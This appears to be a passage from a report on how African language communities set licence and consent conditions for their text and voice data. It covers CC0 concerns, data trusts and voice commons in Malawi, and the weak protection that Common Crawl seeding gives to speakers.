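Language speakers and local researchers have begun to set conditions for handing over text and recordings. The sharpest disagreement is about licences. Data owners who use a CC0 licence give up all their rights, so anyone can use the data for any purpose without paying or giving anything back. Digital Watch's *WS #323 New Data Governance Models for African Nlp Ecosystems* (2025) reports that panellists at a June 2025 discussion of African language data warned that such licences can enable companies to extract value from African data. Lilian Wanzare, a panellist, called for licences and collection methods designed around the communities.

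A licence that bars commercial use also keeps the text out of the products that most speakers would use, and small local companies have the least money to negotiate exceptions. In its statement, the coalition asks for open licences, consent and data sovereignty, but does not explain what happens when a community wants its data kept closed.

Some projects try to keep control of data local. The World Bank pilot in Malawi is a data trust that gathers content under licence from media companies and government archives, according to ITWeb's *Malawi develops Chichewa AI models*. Portulans Institute's *Introducing the Malawi Voice Data Commons* describes a system for reporting emergencies by voice in Chichewa, Chitumbuka and Chiyao, with rules meant to give the communities a say over their data. Mozilla Data Collective, a sharing platform, lets communities publish datasets under terms they set.

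The crawl offers much weaker protection. Common Crawl obeys website owners' instructions to keep crawlers out, but an owner who posts none hasn't agreed to any particular use of the text. A volunteer who submits a newspaper's address may have no connection with the newspaper. Once a page is in the archive, any developer can download it, and deleting the original doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it. Seeding is the cheapest way to add real text in a small language, but it gives the language's speakers the least say over how others use that text.
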